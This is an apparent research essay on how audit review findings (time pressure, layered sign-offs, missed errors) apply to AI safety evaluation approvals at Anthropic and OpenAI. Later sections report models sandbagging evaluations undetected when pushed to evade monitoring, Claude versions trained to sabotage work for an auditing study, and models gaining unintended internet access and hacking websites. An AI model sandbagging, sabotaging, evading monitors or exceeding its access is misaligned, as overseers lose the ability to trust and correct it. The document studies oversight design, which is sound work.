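Less time can also improve a judgment. Expecting a review doesn't remove the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken auditors' reaction to a relevant fact, but time pressure may reduce it. *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing* (Glover, 1997) studied both, and Margheim and colleagues cite its results as evidence that moderate time pressure improves judgment because auditors use less irrelevant information. For example, if Sam has only ten minutes to assess a large unpaid invoice, he may ignore the supplier's new logo.

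Choo (1995), whom Margheim and colleagues also cite, found that performance improved as pressure rose from low to moderate, but declined at higher levels because auditors began to ignore relevant as well as irrelevant information. Psychologists call this pattern of performance under stress the Yerkes-Dodson law. It makes experiments hard to compare, since researchers may differ on what counts as "moderate" or "high" pressure.

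An auditor's experience also affects whether attention narrows onto the right things. Spilker (1995) gave tax professionals and students either 25 or 11 minutes to identify the key words relevant to a task. According to Bennett's summary, the experienced professionals found more key words when they had less time, and they coped better than students who knew the rules but lacked practice.

The effect of time pressure also depends on the task. An experiment by Braun (2000) supported the prediction that auditors under time pressure would concentrate on their main task, gathering evidence on how often misstatements occurred, and pay less attention to what those misstatements were like. An auditor who counts four wrong invoices and moves on may not notice that the same manager approved all four, which could be a sign of fraud. In *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, Bowrin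 and King (2010) found in a field experiment with 63 accountants that time pressure made auditors less effective, but by different amounts on the two tasks they studied.

A heavy workload may lack even the limited benefit of a short time limit. Perry (2015) found that workload pressure did not improve judgment, and contrasts this with Glover's finding that time pressure does. Perry's workload results were not consistently significant, so they are weak evidence of harm. Still, a third month of long hours could plausibly affect people differently from a ten-minute limit on one judgment.

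### Where busy reviewers save time

Reviewers can respond to pressure by reviewing less or by reviewing differently. Bamber and Bylinski (1987), in *The effects of the planning memorandum, time pressure and individual auditor characteristics*, asked 73 managers from ten large firms to estimate how long they would spend on review in an audit case. Time pressure did not significantly change their estimates, but a planning memo that identified some areas of the audit as critical did.

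This is mildly reassuring about managers' intentions, but the experiment measured only what they planned, and nothing in it made the plan hard to keep. A manager may plan 20 hours of review in good faith and then have only 12 left when the staff finish late.

In *How Do Audit Workpaper Reviewers Cope with the Conflicting Pressures*, Agoglia, Brazel and colleagues (2010) studied how reviewers choose between meeting the preparer and reviewing electronically. In their survey, reviewers considered meetings more effective and electronic review more convenient. In the experiment, a heavy workload made reviewers more likely to choose electronic review, but only when the risk of misstatement was low. When the risk was high, they chose to meet the preparer however busy they were.

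Reviewers can sensibly save effort where mistakes are least likely if they have judged the risk correctly. But Coram and colleagues found that preparers cut samples when risk was low, so both groups seem to save effort in the same places, and the losses compound. Suppose preparers normally find 80% of the misstatements in low-risk accounts and reviewers catch half of the rest, so that 10% survive. If time pressure lowers the preparers' rate to 70% and the reviewers' rate to 40%, the share that survives almost doubles, to 18% (0.3 × 0.6). If only the preparers' rate fell, 15% would survive.

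Busy reviewers may also return their notes late, and preparers put less effort into answering late notes.

Supervisors under time pressure may also be more forgiving. Hyatt and Taylor (2013), in *The Effects of Time Budget Pressure and Intentionality on Audit Supervisors' Response*, asked supervisors what they would do if they discovered a false sign-off, in which a staff member records a step as complete without having done it. Supervisors were more likely to say they would report it when the audit's time budget was comfortable rather than tight, and when the false sign-off was deliberate rather than the result of confusion about what the step required.

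It seems fair to blame people less for giving way under heavy pressure, but the firm then hears about the smallest share of false sign-offs on the audits where they are probably most common. Suppose supervisors discover five false sign-offs in a hundred audits with comfortable budgets and report 80% of them. In a hundred audits with tight budgets, they discover 15 and report 40%. The firm would receive four reports from the first group and six from the second, and might conclude that tight budgets make only a small difference when they have tripled the problem. Hyatt and Taylor measured what supervisors said they would do, so the real gap in reporting could be larger or smaller.

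### Deadlines and inconvenient findings

Reviewers must also decide how serious a problem is. In the United States, the auditor of a large listed company gives an opinion on its financial controls as well as on its accounts. The opinion on controls must be adverse if there is a material weakness at year-end, meaning a reasonable possibility that a control will let a material misstatement through. If the auditors find the weakness well before year-end, the client can fix the control and the auditors can test it again. A weakness found in December leaves little time for either, so both the client and the auditors have a reason to hope that it is minor.

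Bennett put this situation to 123 auditors, 102 of them partners. In the case, the client had no evidence of a credit check for three of the 30 new customers in the sample, although the audit plan tolerated only one failure. The audit team had planned the test for early October, but either the auditor or the client had asked to postpone it. The participants rated the seriousness of the weakness from 1 (immaterial) to 9 (material). The averages were:

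| Who caused the delay | Tested in mid-October | Tested in early December | Tested after year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor | 5.35 | 4.31 | 6.00 |
| The client | 5.87 | 6.38 | 7.02 |

The approaching deadline had no effect overall. The average rating was 5.60 in October and 5.37 in December. But in December, auditors who had caused the delay rated the same weakness about two points lower than those whose client had caused it. Bennett's explanation is that people who feel responsible for a tight deadline try to avoid an outcome others would blame them for.

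The gap in December is large, but the evidence that the deadline widened it is weaker. The widening barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only because Bennett tested for an effect in one direction. About 6% of the auditors who received the case replied, so respondents may not be typical.

Auditors who had caused the delay also asked for less evidence that the client had fixed the problem. They wanted to retest about 15 customers on average, compared with 24 when the client was at fault. A shortage of new customers doesn't explain the difference. Only about 16 were left to test after early December, but auditors who had caused the delay chose about 16 in October too, when nearly 50 were still to come. In December, they were less inclined than the other groups to make up for the weak control by testing more of the money customers owed.

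After year-end, when the client could no longer fix the control in time, these auditors again rated the weakness as more serious. A low rating would still have avoided an adverse opinion, so the wish to avoid one can't fully explain why they were lenient in December.

Junior auditors may be less affected because they can pass the decision upwards. In *Staff auditor reporting decisions under time deadline pressure* (Robertson, 2007), 67 accounting students played staff auditors who had information about a possibly material issue. Most reported it regardless of the deadline and of what their senior preferred. Robertson suggests that they wanted both to protect audit quality and to avoid responsibility for the decision. A partner has nobody to pass the decision to, and Bennett's partners were also judging the consequences of a delay that some of them had supposedly caused. If this difference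 holds in practice, junior auditors under deadline pressure can report a finding that a partner then treats as less important.

### Busy seasons in real audits

Heo and colleagues studied 1,016 Korean audits from the 2014 financial year, using the fieldwork dates and hours worked at each rank that the law requires firms to disclose. They counted a date as busy when more than 20% of a firm's clients had fieldwork under way. Audits done mostly in busy periods had more misstatements and larger discretionary accruals, which Hsieh and colleagues also used as a possible sign of lenient auditing.

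In busy periods, firms cut the hours of seniors and managers, whom the study groups together, which suggests that the strain fell on them. The hours of staff auditors, engagement partners and review partners did not change, so their shares of the smaller total rose. Quality suffered less when seniors, managers and staff auditors did a larger share of the work. A larger share for the partners made no such difference. The results were generally similar when the researchers used hours instead of shares.

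Seniors and managers do most of the detailed review, so firms may have been losing that review when they needed it most, and partners may not have been able to replace it. But seniors and managers also do their own testing, and the data don't separate testing from review, so the poorer quality could come from weaker testing, weaker review or both.

Firms could have moved work to quieter months. The busy season harmed audits less when more of the work was done before year-end, but firms did not do more early work for their busy-season clients.

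Other archival studies generally agree but measure workload differently. Heo and colleagues report that Lopez and Peters (2012) also found lower quality under heavy workloads, measured by the share of an office's fees that came from clients with the same year-end. *Workload Leverage and the Effect on Audit Quality* found that the damage affected "accelerated" clients (larger companies that must file earlier) at firms outside the Big Four, but clients with later deadlines at the Big Four, perhaps because fatigue had built up by then.

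These archival studies cover actual audits done under pressure that experiments can't reproduce. But companies with a December year-end may differ from others in ways that affect their accounts, and firms don't choose at random which clients to audit during the busy season. The results are consistent with the experiments on shortcuts, but they don't show how much of the damage a less hurried reviewer would have prevented.

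### What does a reviewer miss in half the time?

Very few experiments have varied how long reviewers have to look for errors. Bamber and Bylinski measured planned hours, Agoglia and colleagues measured the choice of review format, Hyatt and Taylor measured willingness to report a false sign-off, and Bennett measured how serious participants judged a known weakness to be. None of them gave some reviewers less time than others and counted the seeded errors each group found. McDaniel varied the time given to people doing the audit work, not to reviewers.

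Comparing fast and slow reviewers within an experiment does not show what would happen if a firm cut the hours, because reviewers may take longer when they are careful or when they are confused. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, slower reviewers found more errors, but in Bamber and Ramsay's experiment on specialised review, slower reviewers were less accurate.

The effect of time pressure matters when a firm decides how to divide its review time. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the errors in an hour, and each undiscovered error is equally likely to turn up in any given minute. In half an hour, the same reviewer would find about 29% and miss 71%. Two independent reviewers with half an hour each would both miss about 71% of 71%, or 50%, so together they would find as many errors as one reviewer with an hour. A firm that added a second reviewer and halved each reviewer's time would therefore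 gain a signature without catching more errors.

Real reviews probably don't follow such a smooth curve. A reviewer can find a wrong total in the first minute, but may need 40 minutes to understand a test well enough to see that it was the wrong one. In that case, two half-hour reviews would both catch the wrong total but miss the wrong test. Researchers could check this by randomly giving reviewers 30, 60 or 90 minutes with the same file, then counting the mechanical errors, conceptual errors and false alarms in their notes.

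## How far do the findings carry over to AI safety sign-offs?

Applying these experiments to an AI developer means assuming that auditors behave on a real audit roughly as they do in an experiment, and that people who approve AI safety evaluations behave roughly as auditors do. For some findings, the first assumption holds but the second does not.

### From the experiment to the audit firm

Researchers probably plant errors more densely than preparers make them. The Madison file had three in a single search for unpaid bills, and Carrasco's file had eight. Auditors given a file in a research session can guess that something is wrong with it, so they may look harder than they would late in a busy week at work. But they have less at stake than on a real audit, and they can't phone the client about an odd number. The detection rates could therefore be higher or lower than on real audits.

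The density of errors also affects how many review notes identify real errors. Suppose a reviewer queries half of the faulty items in a file and 5% of the sound ones. If eight of 20 items are faulty, 87% of the queries will concern a real error. If two of 200 items are faulty, only 9% will. A reviewer may start writing fewer queries after finding that nine in ten are unfounded, and a single experimental session wouldn't show this change.

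Most of the preparers in these experiments are fictional, like Sam. A senior who will never work with Sam has little reason to fear an awkward conversation or to return a favour, so the experiments may misjudge how relationships affect review. Tan and Jamal avoided this problem by using real audit teams, and Agoglia and colleagues did so by giving reviewers memos that other auditors had written for the experiment. But even these studies lasted only hours, while an audit takes months.

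Many of the samples are also small. With 13 people in each of two groups, as in some of Duh and colleagues' comparisons, a difference must be at least about 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the true difference were 0.4 standard deviations, only about one experiment in six would find a significant difference, and the measured difference in those experiments would be at least twice the true one.

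Replication would correct such exaggerations, but it seems rare. Cameran and colleagues searched for papers on audit teams from 1999 to 2023, mainly in leading accounting journals, and found 79, of which 35 were experiments. The papers made only 225 of the 3,081 citations they could have made to one another, or about 7%. Cameran and colleagues suggest that "tribalism" may be part of the reason, with researchers clustering around a topic, a method or a journal. Researchers who rarely cite one another probably don't often repeat one another's experiments, though the low citation rate doesn't prove this.

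Arguably the best-replicated finding is that higher-ranked auditors are better at finding conceptual errors and lower-ranked auditors are better at finding mechanical ones. Ramsay found this, as did Harding and Trotman. Owhoso and colleagues found it only among auditors working in the industry they specialized in.

Much of the evidence on review also dates from before 2012. Its age matters most for experiments that compare paper with screens or meetings with email, because auditors have since become used to screens and video. Findings about attention or the wish to please a superior are less affected, since neither is likely to have changed much in 20 years.

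Most of the participants were practising auditors doing a task they knew from work, which counts in the experiments' favour. Some results also agree with evidence from real audits. Auditors took shortcuts under time pressure in experiments, and Korean audits done in busy periods had more misstatements. Managers told Gibbins and Trotman that they shaped real files to suit partners, much as preparers in experiments leaned towards a known reviewer's view. The 2015 survey by Trotman and colleagues covers only experiments on judgment and decision making, so comparisons with real audits have to come from other sources.

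Artificial conditions distort detection rates more than comparisons between groups. If a research session makes everyone more alert, it will raise the detection rate in every group, but the better group will probably still be better. So it is reasonable to trust the direction of a well-supported result, to be cautious about its size, and to treat a figure such as "reviewers find half of the errors" as specific to the case files used in the experiment.

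### When AI drafts the workpaper

Audit firms are changing too, and AI tools may now do some of the preparers' work. The research that Cameran and colleagues collected is little help in judging this change, because only seven of the 79 papers concerned the effects of technology, none of the five most-cited papers did, and the search ended with 2023. Regulation has also lagged. The international ethics code for accountants has covered new technologies since December 2024, but the body that sets international auditing standards was still working them into its rules when their review appeared in 2026.

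Reviewers probably treat visible slips as a warning of deeper problems. Beyer and colleagues found that audit reports with wrong dates and misspellings were more often followed by small corrections to the accounts. Suppose 10% of human drafts contain a conceptual error, and that 60% of those drafts also contain a visible slip, compared with 20% of the other drafts. A draft with a slip then has a 25% chance of containing a conceptual error, and a clean draft has about a 5% chance. If an AI tool makes conceptual errors equally often but never makes visible slips, all its drafts look clean, and each has a 10% chance of containing a conceptual error. A reviewer who trusts a clean AI draft as much as a clean human one will underestimate the risk by about half.

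Reviewers may also lose practice at preparing work themselves. In Carrasco's experiment, students who had prepared similar work found more mechanical errors, at least with a manager in the room. A senior who has only reviewed AI drafts would resemble the students who had not prepared similar work. These predictions come from experiments on human drafts, though, and auditors might equally be more suspicious of AI drafts.

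### Who signs off at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company, which makes the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on what its models can do, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains.

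Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must also approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

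The policy requires outside review only when the trust asks for it, or when a report both covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and leaves too much out of its public version for readers to judge the conclusion. The trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report, according to the commentator thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. It is less clear who does the underlying work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) draws on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its research leaders for cybersecurity,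 biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety.

The roles line up roughly as follows:

| Role | Audit firm | Anthropic's Risk Reports | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work and writes it up | Staff auditor | In-house experts | Research teams for each kind of risk |
| Checks it and comments | Senior and manager | Colleagues, usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
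| Decides | Engagement partner | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |
| Stands further back | Second partner, who must approve before the client can use the report | Board and trust, usually informed afterwards | Board committee |

The last row differs most. A second partner can stop an audit report from going out, but Anthropic's board and trust normally learn of a Risk Report after the CEO has approved it, so they are more like readers than reviewers.

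### What an outside reviewer found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gives a detailed public example of errors in a published AI risk assessment in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had already published the report, and it also gave METR an internal review of it.

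The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 did not choose the most reassuring answer at first. Anthropic went back to them, then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR (2026) describes this, in the summary of its original review, as counting a missing response as a negative one.

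This is close to a mechanical error, since anyone with the responses could have counted them. Readers of the public report didn't have the responses. METR learned of the missing answer from its correspondence with Anthropic.

METR also found conceptual errors. The survey's most reassuring option was a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

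Anthropic had also followed up only with employees whose answers suggested more risk. If two of the five worried employees and two of the 11 reassured ones had misread the question, the follow-up would have removed two false alarms and left two cases of false reassurance. METR rated this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

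METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR told Anthropic about the problems. Because it expected the company to correct the description of the survey, it also wrote an updated review without that complaint, much as an audit reviewer clears a review note.

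This one case shows that both kinds of error occur in AI risk reports and can survive until after publication. It can't give a detection rate, because nobody planted the errors and so nobody knows how many METR missed.

### Relying on the preparer's file

Approvers at an AI developer mostly read what the preparers wrote, as audit partners do, so an omission can pass every level of approval. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an example from the August Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging that would have flagged the traffic for review.

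The February report did not address these platforms as a source of risk, so a CEO could have read every page carefully and still missed the gap. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. It also concluded that other problems of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

AI developers also work to deadlines. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) reported that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushing them. External testers have had even less time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, they often received only the final version of a model, shortly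 before its release.

A developer can move its release date more easily than a listed company can move its deadline for filing accounts. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The audit experiments on deadlines would apply less to a developer that often postponed its releases.

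### No agreed right answer

Sam's team decided how much error it would tolerate, and accounting rules determine which year a bill belongs to. AI developers have far fewer standards to work from. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic's threshold for advanced biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" certain groups, but it now covers AI that can substitute for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report accepts that the models may significantly help such groups but concludes that the models don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the revised threshold tracks the danger better. thezvi worries that companies will rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

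The decision attached to a threshold has also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Under the current policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the benefits justify the risks. An error in that judgment is harder to identify than a bill that an auditor has put in the wrong year.

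Researchers could still plant a miscounted survey in an AI evaluation report and see who notices. Planting a wrong overall risk rating would be harder, because experts might not agree that it was wrong. Findings about agreement between reviewers may therefore be easier to reproduce in this setting than findings about accuracy, but agreement is weaker evidence of quality.

### Little feedback, and less of a head start

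Partners overestimated how many errors their staff would find, even though restated accounts, lawsuits and inspections sometimes reveal what reviewers missed. Approvers of AI models can learn very little about catastrophic risks from outcomes, because a safer developer and a riskier one will probably both have clean records. Suppose one developer approves models that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another approves models that each have a 0.1% chance. The first has an 82% chance of releasing 20 models without a catastrophe, and the second has a 98% chance.

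Smaller failures give more feedback, if someone looks for them. In another case thezvi describes, a flaw in a test environment gave Anthropic's models unintended internet access, and staff noticed only during a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Reviewers in an audit firm have usually done the preparer's job themselves, but an AI company's chief executive or board member may never have run a test for biological weapons knowledge, and the methods change quickly. In Owhoso and colleagues' experiment, managers lost their advantage in finding conceptual errors when they reviewed work from an unfamiliar industry. METR is a specialist reviewer, but it did not investigate in depth whether AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, because it lacked expertise in some of them. Anthropic's policy lets different outside reviewers review different sections, which brings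 in more expertise but may leave nobody outside the company to check how the sections fit together.

### Who answers for a mistake

An audit firm gives an opinion on another company's accounts. An AI developer reports on its own model, and it employs both the preparers and the people who approve their work. In this respect, a Risk Report is more like a company's own accounts than an audit.

Audit firms have destroyed review notes for fear of lawsuits, but Anthropic has published criticism of its own report. It can do this partly because it faces different legal and commercial risks, so the audit findings on defensive documentation may not apply.

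The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can penalise them. Anthropic has committed to having a third party check about once a year whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Some governments have begun to regulate, and GovAI traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to company frameworks like Anthropic's. Anthropic's chief executive calls for American legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

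Outside evaluators are the nearest equivalent to an audit firm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was starting to get access similar to an employee's and would publish its assessments. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

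Their independence is also incomplete. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. A similar right would let an audit client suppress any opinion it disliked. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR published the review, but METR wants Anthropic's future checks to cover only the removal of sensitive information.

### AI as subject, preparer and reviewer

In an AI safety evaluation, the model being tested can react to the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, and the evasion results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade. Still, if a model secretly underperformed without being prompted to, the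 result would be wrong even if the evaluators ran the test correctly and recorded the result honestly, and an approver could not find the error by reading more carefully.

AI models can also prepare the evidence. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that once models can automate AI research, they might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it. We don't yet know whether they would work more carefully if they expected a review. Human preparers worry about promotion and dread awkward meetings. A model told to expect a review faces neither, though its training may have taught it to respond in some way. A model that learned to please graders could slant its evidence, as Duh and colleagues' auditors did for a trusting manager, while another model might ignore the notice of review.

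Anthropic has already used a model as a reviewer. According to The Next Web, it gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft August report misrepresented or left out anything. In a 24-minute review, the model found the section candid overall but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, some would have been worth addressing in more detail. It then published the report with the criticisms included.

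No human approver could search that much material in 24 minutes, and a model with access to the records can find omissions that a reader of the report can't. But a model may share blind spots with the models it assesses, or with other copies of itself. If one AI reviewer misses 40% of the errors and a second copy misses 90% of what the first one missed, together they miss 36%. Two independent reviewers that each missed 40% would together miss 16%.

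### Sorting the findings

The audit findings differ in how much they depend on the features that auditing and AI evaluation don't share:

| Audit finding | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss errors of both kinds | Likely | METR found both kinds in a published report |
| Later approvers rarely recover what the preparer left out | Likely | They mostly read the same file |
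| A second opinion adds less when it shares the first one's errors | Likely | This follows from arithmetic, for people and for models |
| People lean towards a view they know their superior holds | Likely, for human preparers | AI company staff also depend on their superiors |
| Hurried preparers accept weaker evidence | Likely, for human preparers | Developers have reported rushed evaluations, though they can move their dates |
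| Senior reviewers catch more conceptual errors | Possibly | They need to know the technical field |
| Expecting a face-to-face review makes people more careful | Possibly | The evidence is old and comes from one profession |
| Knowing the preparer helps on complex work | Possibly | Small, stable teams may resemble audit teams |
| Reviewers find about half of the errors | Don't assume it | The rate depends on which errors researchers planted |
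| Expecting a review improves the work | Don't assume it for AI preparers | The effect in people depends on human motives |

Staff at an AI company could learn their superiors' view before giving their own. METR noticed, for example, that the heading above the key question in Anthropic's survey referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", so employees who read it knew which answer the company expected.

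The finding about senior reviewers is the most likely to mislead an AI developer that applies it carelessly. In an audit firm, higher-ranked reviewers have generally spent more years doing and reviewing the same kind of work. At an AI developer, the person with the final say may have reached that position by running the company, and someone several levels below may be the best judge of whether a survey of 16 people can support a claim of very low risk.

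## What do the findings suggest for the design of layered AI safety sign-offs?

The audit experiments suggest that adding another signature to an AI safety evaluation achieves little if the new signer sees the same summary as everyone else and assumes that somebody has already checked it.

### Three errors in one report

Suppose Ruth, an evaluator at an AI company, tests whether a new model could help an amateur break into a water plant's control system. She concludes that it could not help substantially. Her team lead, a safety committee and an executive must approve her report in turn before the company releases the model.

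Ruth gave the model 50 short hacking tasks. The log shows that it solved 14, but she dropped a digit when she copied the number and reported 4. The company had decided in advance to investigate further if the model solved 10 or more.

She also ran ten simulated break-ins, and the model failed them all. But it had only one attempt at each, and a real attacker could keep trying. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. Given 50 independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

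Finally, Ruth left out a small trial in which two of six amateurs completed a simulated break-in with the model's help. She thought the trial was too badly run to count. She may have been right, but someone who reads only her report can't judge whether she was.

If the team lead can open Ruth's files and the others read only the report, their chances of catching each error are probably something like this:

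| Error | Team lead | Safety committee | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 solved tasks instead of 14 | Good, but only by opening the log | Poor | Poor |
| One attempt at each break-in | Good, with experience of such tests | Good, if a member knows how to test models | Poor |
| Missing trial | Fair, if the team lead had heard of it | Almost none | Almost none |

Even expert reviewers can miss a miscount when they lack the underlying records. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that all five employees who gave worrying answers in Anthropic's staff survey later changed them. It discovered that an answer was missing only the second time it reviewed a report that relied on the survey.

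Ruth's shortage of attempts also has a real counterpart. Some of Anthropic's 2024 evaluations did not use best-of-N, in which a model tries several times and the evaluators keep its best answer. Anthropic disclosed this gap in its internal report on the model's capabilities, so the approvers could allow for it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach. An approver who applied the lower-bound rule to Ruth's report would conclude only that the model had not succeeded yet.

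### Why the layers don't simply multiply

Suppose the team lead, the committee and the executive review in turn, and each catches 60% of the errors that reach them, whatever the other layers do. Each misses 40%, so 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the errors get through all three.

If the committee and the executive trust the team lead and each catch only 20% of what reaches them, the share that gets through is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 25.6%, which is four times the earlier 6.4%. The company would need nine such layers after the team lead, instead of two, to get below 6.4%.

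| Arrangement | Calculation | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead alone | 0.4 | 40% |
| Team lead and an independent committee | 0.4 × 0.4 | 16% |
| Three independent layers | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 6.4% |
| Committee and executive trust the team lead | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 25.6% |
| The same, but the team lead also relaxes and catches only 40% | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 38.4% |

Two independent layers therefore do better than three when the later reviewers trust the earlier ones. If the team lead also relaxes because two more people will read the report, the three layers do barely better than one careful team lead. The rates are invented, but Owhoso and colleagues found that audit teams reviewing in sequence caught fewer mechanical errors than the same kinds of people working separately.

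The three layers can also miss 25.6% of errors without any reviewer trusting another's work. Suppose a quarter of errors, like the missing trial, are impossible to see from the report, and each layer independently catches 80% of the rest. Each layer alone would still catch 60% of all errors. Together, the three would miss the quarter that can't be seen from the report, plus 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of the other three-quarters, which again comes to 25.6%.

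These two problems need different remedies. Telling the committee to be more sceptical of the team lead might reduce misplaced trust, but it won't reveal a trial that isn't in the report.

### How well does the evidence support each remedy?

The table below grades the evidence that each design choice would help, not how much it would help. "Strong" means that several studies or real cases support the choice, for a reason that should also apply at an AI developer. "Moderate" means that one or two experiments support the choice, or that the evidence concerns a closely related question. "Speculative" means that the evidence is mixed or indirect.

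| Design choice | Main audit evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with different expertise, who all look for every kind of error | Ramsay; Harding and Trotman; Bamber and Ramsay | Strong |
| Raw evidence, including contrary results, sent with the report | Ricchiute; Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis | Strong |
| Approvers' preferences withheld until others have weighed the evidence | Wilks; Turner; Duh and colleagues | Strong |
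| Live questioning of the preparer | Brazel and colleagues; Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel | Moderate |
| Prompt review, and a check that preparers resolved the notes | Lambert and Agoglia | Moderate |
| Protected review time | Asare, Trompeter and Wright; Heo and colleagues | Moderate |
| Planted errors to measure detection | Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski; the 2009 study of feedback | Moderate |
| First judgments made without the preparer's name or conclusion | Tan and Jamal; Frank and Hoffman | Speculative |

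AI developers don't seem to have published controlled comparisons of any of these choices, so even a strong grade depends on the assumption that the people who approve evaluations behave somewhat like auditors.

### Different expertise, same job

Ruth's committee needs someone who knows how attackers get into water plants and someone who knows how to bring out a model's full abilities. The expert on attacks might never ask how many attempts the model had. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask outside specialists for an opinion, but OpenAI notes that they may not be AI experts. Their opinion therefore can't replace that of someone who tests models.

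Both committee members should read the whole report, since Bamber and Ramsay's reviewers were less accurate when they looked for only one type of error. This takes more of the experts' time, but the company can recover some of it by having software copy results straight from the log, so that no expert has to check for copying errors such as dropped digits.

Sign-offs that use AI reviewers also need a variety of them. METR advised Anthropic to use several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking the models' judgments, because a single system might miss something important.

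### What to send with the report

Audit research offers less direct support for sending reviewers the raw evidence than its grade might suggest. In the fraud-assessment experiment, reviewers who had the original client information corrected about two-thirds of the distortion in misleading memos, but there was no comparison group without that information. The evidence from AI developers is more direct.

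In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. They then tested whether a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit could tell these models from two harmless ones.

An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, along with summaries and average scores. Only one of the three saboteurs could be identified from its overall results. A human researcher, who didn't know which models were which, also read some of the most suspicious transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

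The automated auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. An executive who reads only the top page of Ruth's report faces the same problem. The test was small, and random guessing would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, so the reason for the auditor's failure is more informative than the score.

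Raw records are useful only if someone reads them. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's models gained unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. According to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, the first incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, until Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts.

But a committee can't read everything, and more material can make judgment worse, as it seemed to for the auditors who wrote the longest fraud memos. Ruth could instead attach a list of every test her team started, finished or not, with links to the records. The committee could read the most worrying records and a random sample of the rest. If the team had to register tests before running them, the trial with the amateurs would appear on the list without a result. (An informal trial that nobody registered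 would still be missing.)

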